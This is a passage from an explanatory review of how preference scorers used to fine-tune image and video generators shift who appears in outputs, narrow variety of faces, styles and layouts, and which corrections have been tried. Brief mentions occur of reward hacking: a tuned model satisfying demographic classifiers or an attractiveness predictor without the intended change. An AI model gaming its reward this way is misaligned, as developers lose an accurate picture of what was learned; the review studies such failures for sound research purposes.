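These comparisons can't isolate a scorer's effect, especially for T2V-Turbo, whose developers also distilled VideoCrafter-2 into a faster model. Distillation alone may explain much of the increase in men. A distilled version of VideoCrafter-2 without preference tuning had a gender skew of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the original and 0.83 for T2V-Turbo.

Cai and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner experiment, tuning that distilled model separately with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. They followed T2V-Turbo's method, which uses the scorer's gradient on decoded frames while the model continues to learn from its teacher. The table gives the results, with the ethnicity figures corrected in the same way. The share of men comes from prompts that name an ethnic group, and the other columns come from prompts that don't.

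| Model | Men | White | Middle Eastern | Black | East Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 89.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 92.9% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 88.3% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Tuning with each scorer made the gender it had scored higher more common in the model's output. HPSv2.0 had scored men higher in the generated still images, and tuning with it made men more common. HPSv2.1 and PickScore had scored women slightly higher, and tuning with them made women more common, although men remained the majority. The three runs had the same starting point and training method, so this is good evidence that the choice of scorer affects who appears.

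The sizes of the changes are harder to explain. With HPSv2.0, the gap was 0.60 standard deviations, and the odds of depicting a man rose by a factor of 2.4. With HPSv2.1, the gap was only 0.10 in the other direction, but the odds fell by a factor of 5.8. If the tilting formula applied with the same penalty and similar score distributions, the smaller gap would have had a much smaller effect.

Part of the reason may be that HPSv2.0 had little room to increase the number of men, which can't rise if all ten videos of an activity already show men. The three runs may also have raised their scores by different amounts. Or HPSv2.1 may favour women more strongly in these video frames than in the still images used to measure its gap, as it seemed to do in close-up portraits.

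The gaps within ethnic groups were even less useful for prediction. In the still images, PickScore favoured men among Indian people and strongly favoured women among Latino people. Yet after tuning with PickScore, the share of men fell most among Indian people, from 93% to 62%, and least among Latino people, from 93% to 86%.

The corrected figures also show that ethnic balance worsened with HPSv2.1. The White share rose from 89.0% to 92.9%, and the number of videos of Black people fell from five to zero, although Cai and colleagues say this scorer improved the balance for both groups. The −0.4352 that the paper cites as a large fall in Latino representation is the change in gender skew among Latino people. The paper's separate statistical analysis uses slightly different counts, with one or two videos of Latino people where this table has none, but it also implies that the White share rose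 to about 93%.

For HPSv2.0, the changes partly match its earlier ethnicity scores. The model had scored Middle Eastern people highest and White people lowest, and after tuning the Middle Eastern share rose while the White share fell slightly. HPSv2.1 had scored Latino people highest, but they remained almost absent after tuning. This is less surprising given that tuning changes the odds of what a model already draws. If Latino people appear in one video out of 1,000, a tenfold increase would bring them to only about 1%.

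Ethnicity and gender labels also became more consistent within each video. The share of videos with the same ethnicity label in all 16 frames rose from 57% to 83% after tuning with HPSv2.1. For gender, it rose from 88% to 98% with HPSv2.0. Cai and colleagues worry that stable, polished videos make stereotypes more persistent and harder to notice. That is plausible, but greater consistency isn't itself a sign of bias. Sharper faces are probably easier to label, and gender labels also became more consistent with HPSv2.1 and PickScore, even though tuning with those two models reduced the excess of men.

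### Two tuned image models

Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two image generators. They used AlignProp to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2.1 score, with prompts from that scorer's dataset, and DRaFT to train a small diffusion model on PickScore. The small model generates only faces in the style of the CelebA-HQ celebrity portraits and takes no text prompt, so they gave PickScore the same prompt for every image. Both runs lasted three epochs, and they generated 5,000 images after each one.

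Predicted attractiveness tended to rise during training in both models. It also varied less from face to face, but this is weak evidence that the faces became more alike, because the predictor's scale ends at 1 and scores near the top have less room to differ.

The team measured demographic changes only for the model trained with DRaFT. They generated 1,000 faces before tuning and 1,000 afterwards from the same starting noise, so they could compare each face with its counterpart. A classifier labelled the later faces as younger and more often female. Faces labelled non-White before tuning were also often labelled White afterwards.

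The change in age fits PickScore's strong correlation with the label "young" in edited portraits. The change in race is harder to explain, because PickScore lowered the share of White people when Abdel Magid and colleagues used it for noise optimisation, and left that share almost unchanged in the video experiment.

The face model learned from celebrity photographs, which probably show mostly White people. If fine-tuning made its outputs less varied, faces could move towards this majority even if PickScore scored all races equally. The experiment has no control to rule this out. Tuning the same model with a score unrelated to people, such as the formula for visual detail used in the noise experiments, would show how much of the change comes from PickScore.

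### Variety among the people shown

These results concern which groups appear, not how varied the people are. One common measure of variety is Simpson's index:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k groups. The index is the probability that two people drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different groups. For 70 women and 30 men, it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42. It is also 0.42 for 30 women and 70 men, so the index doesn't show which group is more common.

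Across all 420 videos, the index for ethnicity was nearly the same with VideoCrafter-2 (0.202) and T2V-Turbo (0.201), even though East Asian people almost disappeared with T2V-Turbo and Middle Eastern people became more than twice as common.

Tuning can also make the people depicted more varied in one attribute and less varied in another. When Cai and colleagues tuned their video model with HPSv2.1, the index for gender rose from about 0.18 to 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups, but the index for ethnicity fell from 0.20 to 0.13. A developer who checked only gender would conclude that tuning had made the model's output more varied.

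Simpson's index also gives little weight to rare groups. Tuning with HPSv2.0 removed every Black and East Asian person from the videos made with neutral prompts, but the overall ethnicity index rose from 0.20 to 0.23 because the split between White and Middle Eastern people became less uneven. Counting how many groups appear would show this loss, but whether a rare group appears in 420 videos depends heavily on chance.

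The result also depends on whether researchers calculate the index for all the videos together or separately for each activity. Cai and colleagues calculated it for each activity and averaged the results. For HPSv2.0, this average fell from 0.143 to 0.126, while the index for all the videos together rose. Both can happen if one group becomes concentrated in a few activities. For example, if a model shows only Middle Eastern people praying and only White people cooking, ethnicity varies across its videos but not within either activity. The fall in the average is not statistically significant, so it is only a hint that the link between ethnicity and activity became stronger.

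### Faces, styles and layouts

Simpson's index requires sorting people into groups, so it misses differences within a group. A hundred images of White male doctors have an index of zero whether they show a hundred different men or the same man every time. Researchers measure variety within a group by comparing the images directly.

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied the images made from one prompt are by averaging the DreamSim distance between every pair. DreamSim is a model designed to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. The average falls when the images become more alike in almost any visible way, including pose and lighting, so a developer can't tell from it whether the people depicted changed.

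*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures several kinds of variety separately. It uses "preference mode collapse" to mean a tuned model's tendency to settle on a narrow range of high-scoring images. Its benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four measures.

The prompts for the face measure ask for portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face recognition model converts each face to a vector. The measure is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, so a lower number means more varied faces. The layout measure compares where objects appear in several images from the same prompt. The tonal measure adds up how much the images differ in saturation, brightness and contrast.

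For style, the prompts name 27 art styles from WikiArt. The program finds the real painting closest in style to each generated image and counts how many different paintings it finds. It then estimates how many it would find with unlimited images, and divides this by the same estimate for a set of real paintings. If a model drew everything in one style, its images would match the same few paintings and its score would be low.

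The team tuned the image generator FLUX with three existing methods, using HPSv2.1 as the scorer. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are versions of GRPO, while SRPO uses the scorer's gradient. The team repeated the runs with CLIP as a second scorer. The table includes the GRPO runs with HPSv2.1 alone and with both scorers.

| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
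|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO with CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, both GRPO methods raised the HPSv2.1 score and reduced every kind of variety. Flow-GRPO lost the most variety, and its style coverage fell by three-quarters. Because the prompts asked for different faces and styles, the loss of variety was partly a failure to follow instructions. Flow-GRPO's score on GenEval, which tests how accurately a model draws the requested objects, also fell from 0.66 to 0.52.

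People noticed the difference too. Twenty evaluators compared five models and picked the one that best reflected the requested variety. They chose untuned FLUX 27% of the time for tone and 18% for style, compared with 8% and 9% for Flow-GRPO. The team's own model was among the five and took many of the votes, but that doesn't explain why untuned FLUX beat Flow-GRPO.

The table is weaker evidence about which method is best. The GRPO models trained for 300 steps and SRPO for only 20, and SRPO's final HPSv2.1 score was below that of untuned FLUX. SRPO may have kept more variety because it optimised the score less. Chen and colleagues also took Flow-GRPO's settings from a run with PickScore, so settings chosen for HPSv2.1 might have caused less damage. Comparing the methods at equal scores would be fairer.

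Adding CLIP reduced most of the losses. With DanceGRPO, faces became more varied than those from untuned FLUX, but style coverage fell even further than with HPSv2.1 alone. A single diversity score combining face and style variety could have hidden the loss of styles.

The face measure also can't show whether the portraits converged on one demographic group, since two White women may look very different while a Latino man and a Middle Eastern man may look alike. Face recognition models may also place people of the same perceived race or gender closer together, so the rise in similarity could come from a narrower mix of groups, from repeated features within each group, or both. Labelling the perceived race and gender of the people in these portraits would help separate these explanations, because each prompt already states who should appear.

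### How one kind of image takes over

Researchers had seen tuned models collapse to very similar images by 2023, in the work on DRaFT and AlignProp described earlier. Liu and colleagues explain why this happens when a scorer rates each image separately. They divide a model's outputs for one prompt into modes, meaning distinct kinds of picture. If mode k has share wₖ and average score rₖ, its share changes during training according to

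dwₖ/dt = wₖ × (rₖ − average score over all modes)

Modes that score above the average grow, and those that score below it shrink. As low-scoring modes disappear, the average rises, so a mode that was growing can begin to shrink. Eventually only the highest-scoring mode remains.

Suppose a model draws doctors in four compositions, each a quarter of the time, with average scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. At t = 10, the shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. At t = 30, the first composition makes up 95% of the images. Simpson's index, applied to compositions instead of people, falls from 0.75 to 0.52 and then to 0.09. If each composition shows women and men equally often, the gender balance stays the same.

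The same equation describes a shift in who appears, with female and male doctors as the modes. Its solution has the same form as the tilting formula, with longer training corresponding to a weaker penalty. But the equation assumes that training changes only how often each mode appears, and in practice training also changes what the images in a mode look like.

A KL penalty should slow the loss of variety, but Liu and colleagues argue that the usual version is weakest in the early denoising steps, which affect variety most. To test the effect of these steps, they generated groups of images that shared their first steps and then separated. Images that shared more steps were more alike, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity, as measured by DreamSim. This agrees with the earlier AlignProp experiments, in which the early steps mostly determined what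 was in the picture.

The penalty at each step is the squared difference between the tuned and base models' predictions, divided by a term that grows with the random noise. The noise is strongest in the early steps, so the same change adds least to the penalty there. A tuned model can therefore settle on one composition, or perhaps one kind of person, without a large penalty. The team measured overall visual similarity, so whether early steps matter as much for perceived race or gender is still untested.

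### Narrower styles and narrower cultures

The fall in style coverage is direct evidence that tuning with HPSv2.1 can narrow a generator's range of art styles, but it doesn't show which styles were lost. The models could have drawn every style a little less distinctly, or drawn impressionist scenes well while turning every request for cubism into a glossy illustration. Chen and colleagues give examples of the second failure, including a smooth, heavily rendered picture in response to a request for minimalism. Reporting coverage for each of the 27 styles would show how common that failure is.

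The measure is also a poor test of cultural narrowing. WikiArt consists mostly of Western art, so a model could lose the ability to imitate Persian miniatures or Chinese ink painting with little effect on its score. Depictions of everyday life could also become narrower without any change in art style, for example if every wedding came to resemble an American one.

The prompts and ratings in CulturalFrames would be a good starting point for measuring this. Researchers could generate images of weddings, festivals and family meals for its ten countries before and after tuning, and ask people from each country to rate both sets. They would also need to compare images across countries. If images of weddings in India and Poland became more alike after tuning and local ratings fell, that would be strong evidence of cultural narrowing. If they became more alike but ratings held steady, the change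 might be limited to lighting or composition.

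## What a fair scorer would do, and the corrections tried

Developers have to decide what a scorer should do before they can correct it. Researchers use or imply at least four standards. Invariance requires equal scores for matched images that differ only in the person's group, unless the prompt names a group. Parity requires a generator to show every group equally often when the prompt is neutral. Population matching uses real figures, such as the share of women among one country's doctors, to set how often each group should appear. Preference fidelity requires scores that predict what users would choose, whatever their reasons.

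### How the standards conflict

Suppose a generator draws 20% of its doctors as women, as in the earlier example, and a developer fine-tunes it with a KL penalty at β = 0.25. In the real workforce, 40% of doctors are women. Raters choose a male doctor over an otherwise equal female doctor 55% of the time. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each gender. The table shows the score gap that would satisfy each standard and the share of women that gap would produce.

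| Standard | Score gap needed | Women's share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | None | 20% |
| Parity | 0.35 in favour of women | 50% |
| Population matching | 0.25 in favour of women | 40% |
| Preference fidelity | 0.20 in favour of men | 10% |

A scorer that gives men and women equal scores keeps the base model's skew towards men, so a scorer has to favour women to produce parity. A scorer that accurately reproduces the raters' slight preference for men halves the share of women.

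Parity and population matching also depend on the generator and the strength of the penalty, β. The scorer that produced an even split here would leave women at 26% if β were 1. With β at 0.25 and a generator that started with 60% women, the same scorer would raise their share to 86%.

Base models differ in which gender they over-represent. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that the prompt "a clear photo of a person" often produces mostly women. The video model that Cai and colleagues tuned showed about 90% men. A scorer built to favour women would make that video model more balanced, but would increase the imbalance in a model that already produces mostly women.

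### The case for each standard

Invariance is a natural standard for comparing individual pictures because a researcher can test it with a counterfactual image set, without deciding how many women or Latino people ought to appear. Mannering and colleagues propose a version in which attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt explicitly asks for it.

Cai and colleagues reject a neutral scorer for tuning because they expect it to reinforce the base model's imbalance. According to the tilting formula, it would preserve the imbalance without increasing it. Their objection still matters to a developer who wants a more balanced generator, because a neutral score would not reduce the imbalance.

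The argument for parity is that a prompt for "a person" gives no reason to draw one group more often than another. Cai and colleagues use equal shares as a diagnostic for what a model assigns by default, and stress that equal shares aren't always appropriate. The target also depends on how researchers divide people into groups. An equal share for White people is 20% with the five racial categories in *HoloFair* and 14.3% with the seven that Cai and colleagues use.

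Parity can also conflict with facts that a prompt implies. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) review 36 papers and warn that aiming for equal shares can produce inaccurate and offensive pictures. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. They add that varied outputs don't guarantee inclusion, meaning users' own sense of belonging and representation.

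Population matching would avoid some of these errors. Wan and colleagues cite a study in which Stable Diffusion drew over 80% of "inmates" with dark skin, although people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. Skin tone and race aren't the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the generator exaggerated a real difference. But choosing the population is difficult. The demographics of doctors vary by country and decade, and prison figures partly reflect how police and courts treat different groups. For a prompt such as "a trustworthy person", there are no matching statistics.

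A scorer whose gaps follow real-world frequencies, as Abdel Magid and colleagues found for many occupations, doesn't meet this standard either, because tuning applies those frequencies to a generator that may already reflect them. Suppose 10% of real nurses are men and a generator draws them at that rate. If the scorer favours female nurses by 0.25, tuning with β at 0.25 reduces the men's share to about 4%.

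The argument for preference fidelity is that a preference model is meant to measure what people prefer. A pollster who adjusted answers towards what people ought to think would no longer be measuring opinion. On this view, a developer who wants balanced pictures should add that goal separately, where others can see and dispute it. Developers already test preference models largely for fidelity, by checking how often their scores agree with people's recorded choices.

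One reply is that optimising for HPSv2.1 could override a user's explicit request for an unattractive face. The score may have reflected what raters generally like, but not what the prompt requested. Another reply is that the recorded preferences belong to particular people. HPSv2 learned from the choices of 57 contractors, and 50 AI enthusiasts supplied most of the ratings in one of the LAION predictor's datasets.

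Some recorded choices may be mistakes about quality rather than preferences. In the experiment with raters, people favoured attractive faces even when asked about image fidelity, so a scorer that reproduces their answers also reproduces their mistake. Someone who thinks a scorer should match people's preferences could therefore still object to most existing preference data.

### One score or several

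Taylor and colleagues argue that taste is too subjective and too bound up with values for a single number to represent it, so they oppose building a better universal aesthetic predictor. They recommend measures that describe a picture without ranking it. In their view, a photorealism score is harmless by itself but becomes a problem when developers treat photorealism as the way pictures ought to look.

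Taylor and colleagues find an early example of this approach in AVA, one of the predictor's training datasets. Its creators grouped photography contests to identify 14 styles, including motion blur and long exposure. A newer example is Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, a generator whose developers set out to improve its handling of Chinese visual elements. Descriptions like these could help artists choose a model that suits their work. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt this approach willingly, because admitting that different models suit different purposes weakens a claim to have the best one.

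A developer who filters a billion images using separate measures still has to decide which ones to keep, and combining the measures requires weights. But others can examine that choice if the developer reports selecting for photorealism, whereas reporting only that the images were the "most aesthetic" hides it. Descriptive measures can also be biased. A score for facial attractiveness, for example, depends on who labelled the faces.

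Taylor and colleagues also question whether being included in training data is a benefit. The LAION images that score above 6.5 come disproportionately from independent artists and photographers, who didn't agree to this use. Some of these artists have since lost work to image generators. The researchers warn that more images of women could worsen sexual abuse through AI, citing "nudification" apps and people who used Grok to make sexual images of women and girls. They acknowledge that outsiders can't tell whether these products used LAION's data or predictor.

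This warning is about whose pictures developers collect, so parity in the output wouldn't necessarily address it. A filter that let in more photographs of an under-represented group could make outputs more balanced while exposing the people in those photographs to new harms. Changing the scorer used in tuning doesn't require more photographs of real people, but it can't undo the harm from pictures the base model has already learned from.

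### Changing the question put to raters

The most direct correction is to collect different preference data. Mannering and colleagues found less bias when they asked about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference. They consider this finding more durable than their mathematical correction, because better wording could keep some of the bias out of the data.

One suggestion is to test other wordings, time limits and separate ratings for different qualities. Slower participants seemed less biased, so a minimum viewing time seems more promising than a maximum. Separate ratings may not be enough, because MPS already learned separate scores and still favoured attractive faces.

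Rewording the question put to raters also changes what the scorer measures. A scorer trained only on fidelity judgements might lose useful information about composition or colour along with the preference for attractive faces. Checking this would require training a scorer on the answers to each question, but the wording experiment only collected the answers. It also tested only portraits, so it doesn't show whether wording affects preferences for one race or gender.

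### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also corrected existing scores. If S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness, the adjusted score Ŝ is

Ŝ = S + b₀ × A + b₁

When a scorer favours attractive faces, b₀ is negative, so the formula subtracts more from the scores of more attractive faces. A program chooses b₀ and b₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

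The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about a face's adjusted score from its attractiveness. It is zero only when the two are independent. λ balances the terms, and the researchers set it to eight times the variance of the original scores.

They generated 10,000 pictures with each of five generators, using prompts that describe faces without mentioning attractiveness. For each generator and scorer, they fitted the two coefficients on 1,000 pictures and tested them on the other 9,000. The table gives the correlation between predicted attractiveness and the score before and after the adjustment.

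| Scorer | FLUX.2 Klein | LongCat-Image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

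The correlation between attractiveness and score fell in all 20 cases. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 0.33 to 0.09. If the relationship is roughly linear, the correction lowers the score of a face one standard deviation more attractive than average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The adjusted scores would still correlate with the originals at about 0.97, so most of the ranking would stay the same.

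The formula can remove only a straight-line trend, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee that the score is independent of attractiveness. If the score rises quickly between plain and average faces and then levels off, some dependence will remain. Errors in the model that predicts attractiveness also carry into the correction. If that model mistakes good lighting for a good-looking face, subtracting its prediction will penalise good lighting. If it rates one racial group as more attractive, the adjustment will lower that group's scores, which could narrow an existing racial gap or open a new one.

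The formula doesn't take the prompt into account, so when a prompt specifies an attractive face, a developer would have to turn the adjustment off to meet the researchers' own standard.

As fitted here, the adjustment wouldn't fix a leaderboard either. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the mutual information, so the best b₁ keeps each generator's average score unchanged. A generator that draws unusually attractive people would therefore keep its advantage in a ranking by average score. Removing that advantage would require using the same coefficients for every generator.

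Mannering and colleagues tested the adjusted score only on finished pictures and did not optimise a generator for it. Optimisation would be a harder test because it can push scores several standard deviations beyond those in the calibration pictures, where the same slope may no longer fit. It could also avoid the penalty by producing faces that people find attractive but the predictor does not rate as attractive. Repeating the experiment with the prompt for an unattractive face, using the adjusted HPSv2.1 score, would show whether the correction restores the user's control.

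### Training scorers to favour one gender

Cai and colleagues tested whether changing the preference data could steer a generator. They took their FLUX pictures of 42 activities and paired men with women of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. They made two datasets from these pairs, one with the man's picture always marked as preferred and the other with the woman's. The prompts named the ethnicity and activity but not the gender.

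Each dataset has 2.94 million such pairs. They appear to reuse the same 58,800 pictures, since 294 combinations of ethnicity and activity times 100 pictures of men times 100 pictures of women equals 2.94 million. The researchers added 537,660 pairs from HPDv2 to provide other kinds of images, so about 85% of the training pairs taught the scorer only which gender to prefer.

They trained a version of CLIP on each dataset and used each version to tune the same distilled video model as in their earlier experiment. The table gives each scorer's gap on the FLUX pictures, in standard deviations, and the share of men in the tuned model's videos. A positive gap means men scored higher.

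| Scorer used for tuning | Score gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Trained to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |
| HPSv2.1, for comparison | −0.10 | 61% |

Reversing the labels reversed the direction of the shift, which is strong evidence that preference data can control who appears. The gaps are weaker evidence, because the test pictures seem to be the same ones the scorers trained on. The HPDv2 pairs may explain why the gaps are also lopsided, since HPSv2.0 learned from that dataset and favours men.

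The size of the shift remains hard to predict. The scorer trained to prefer women had a much larger measured gap than HPSv2.1 but changed the videos slightly less. A developer aiming for parity would therefore have to tune a model, count the people in its output and try again. Cai and colleagues propose searching for the best mixture of the two datasets, but they trained scorers only on each dataset separately.

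An average of 65% men also hides differences between groups and activities. After tuning with the scorer that prefers women, men made up 55% of the East Asian people shown and about 70% of the Black people. The shift towards women was especially clear for baking, sleeping and sweeping. A model could reach 50% overall by showing women baking and men exercising, which would strengthen a stereotype. Preference data would therefore need a separate mixture for each activity.

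Such a scorer would also measure quality poorly outside tuning. If developers used it to compare generators, a model could rank higher just by generating more images of women.

### Rewarding a varied set of images

Other methods leave the scorer alone and add a reward for balance during tuning. Fair-GRPO, the method in *HoloFair*, generates a group of images for one prompt and uses classifiers to label each person's gender, age and race. For two categories, the reward for an image in category k is approximately

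log((N − Nₖ) / Nₖ)

Here N is the number of images and Nₖ is the number in that category. If eight of ten doctors are men, each picture of a man gets a reward of −1.39 and each picture of a woman gets +1.39. With five of each, every picture gets zero. For attributes with more than two categories, the program subtracts the average reward over the categories, so an even split still gives zero. It also limits extreme values and adds up the rewards for the three attributes.

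Because the reward depends on the current mix, it works whether the base model draws too many men or too many women. A fixed preference for women couldn't correct a model that already draws too many women. The HoloFair paper reports that the method made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium much more balanced while keeping image quality high. It also discusses reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the classifiers without doing what the developers intended.

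Counting works poorly for rare groups. If a group appears in 1% of a model's pictures, a set of ten will contain none of its members 90% of the time, so the scorer has nothing to reward. Broad categories can also hide missing groups. The racial scheme in *HoloFair* puts several groups under "Others", so a model could fill that quota with Middle Eastern people and never show a Latino person.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, treat variety as a property of a set of images. Their method, MultiMaxPO, gives every image a score for each category, takes the highest score in the set for each category, and adds these maximums:

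G = Σ over categories d of max over images i of r_d(xᵢ)

The maximum has to be taken before the sum. If each image's category scores add up to one, summing them first gives every image the same total, regardless of who it shows. Taking the maximum for each category first rewards an image only for categories in which it scores highest in the set.

With clear-cut categories and sets of k images, the expected value of G is the sum of 1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ over all categories, where q_d is the probability of category d. If 20% of the doctors a model draws are women, the expected value for a set of two doctors is 0.36 for women plus 0.96 for men, or 1.32. An even split raises it to 1.5, the maximum. When k is 1, the sum is always 1, so a reward of this kind can't encourage balance if it is applied to single images.

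Onoda and colleagues first tested the idea on colours, which a program can measure directly from pixels. Over sets of 12 images, the average best score for seven colours rose from 0.236 to 0.370, while tuning on single images gave 0.227. For people, they trained on 1,080 neutral prompts and used CLIP to score five categories of perceived race and two of perceived gender. They measured balance with a Fairness Score, which is 1 when all categories appear equally often and 0 when only one appears.

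The score rose by 0.22 to 0.36 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 with FLUX.1-dev. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, could mean that the share of pictures showing White people fell from 84% to 60% and the share showing each of the other four groups grew from 4% to 10%. MultiMaxPO also did better than a baseline that counts categories the way Fair-GRPO does, while measures of image quality and fit with the prompt held steady.

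CLIP supplied the training labels, so the model could have learned to change the labels CLIP assigns without changing the people in the images much. Two of the three automatic evaluators had no role in training, which reduces this concern, but human judgements would be a better check. The Fairness Score also pools all prompts, so a model that drew only female nurses and only male pilots could score perfectly on gender. The training objective works against this by rewarding variety within each prompt.

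A reward for balance doesn't correct the scorer used alongside it, so the original preference can return if a developer later tunes the model for HPS or selects its best pictures with ImageReward. Wan and colleagues note that retraining can also degrade a generator's images or make it forget some of what it had learned.

Some diversity methods don't use demographic categories. Liu and colleagues developed DiverseGRPO, a version of GRPO that aims to keep a model from producing nearly identical images. In their work on preference mode collapse, Chen and colleagues introduced D²-Align, which counteracts the scorer's biases during tuning, and they report both higher preference scores and more variety. These methods avoid arguments about how to classify people, but a model could vary its lighting and composition while still drawing mostly White men.

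### Scorers for individual users

A personalised scorer addresses the complaint that one group's taste decides for everyone. The method in *Personalize at Test Time* combines several existing scorers into a weighted sum, with separate weights for each user. It fits the weights to a limited number of the user's choices between two images. In tests with simulated users whose true weights were known, the fitted mixture represented varied tastes better than the best single scorer.

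A mixture of scorers can use only what those scorers measure. If they all favour younger faces, any mixture with positive weights will too, even for a user who doesn't.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes PIGReward, which uses images that a user preferred and rejected to infer which qualities matter to that user. It then judges new images by those qualities and explains the result in words. It needs no separate training for each user. The explanations come closer to the descriptive evaluation that Taylor and colleagues want, and a user could object to a criterion that seems wrong. However, a model's written explanation may not match what determined its choice.

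The measured gains are modest so far. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) presents PAMELA, a scorer that predicts individual users' ratings. Given two images, PAMELA picked the one the user preferred 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. It also predicted the average taste of all users better than HPSv3 did, so some of the two-point gain may come from its training data rather than personalisation. Either individual tastes overlap a great deal, or the scorers still miss much of how those tastes differ.

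Personalising a scorer brings it closer to preference fidelity but can move it further from the other standards. If a user always picked young White faces, their scorer would favour those faces, and their neutral prompts would produce less varied people. This may be acceptable for someone making pictures for private use, but it is harder to defend for a news site or an advertising agency, where one person's choices affect what many others see.

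Developers also can't use personal scorers to decide which images to include in training data or how to tune a model that everyone shares. For these jobs, they could train separate scorers on the choices of different communities. Chang and Chen's scorer is a step in this direction, since it was trained on people's judgments of pictures of their own countries. But tastes also differ within a community, as they did between French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss raters, and a developer who combines several community scorers still has to decide how much weight to give each one.
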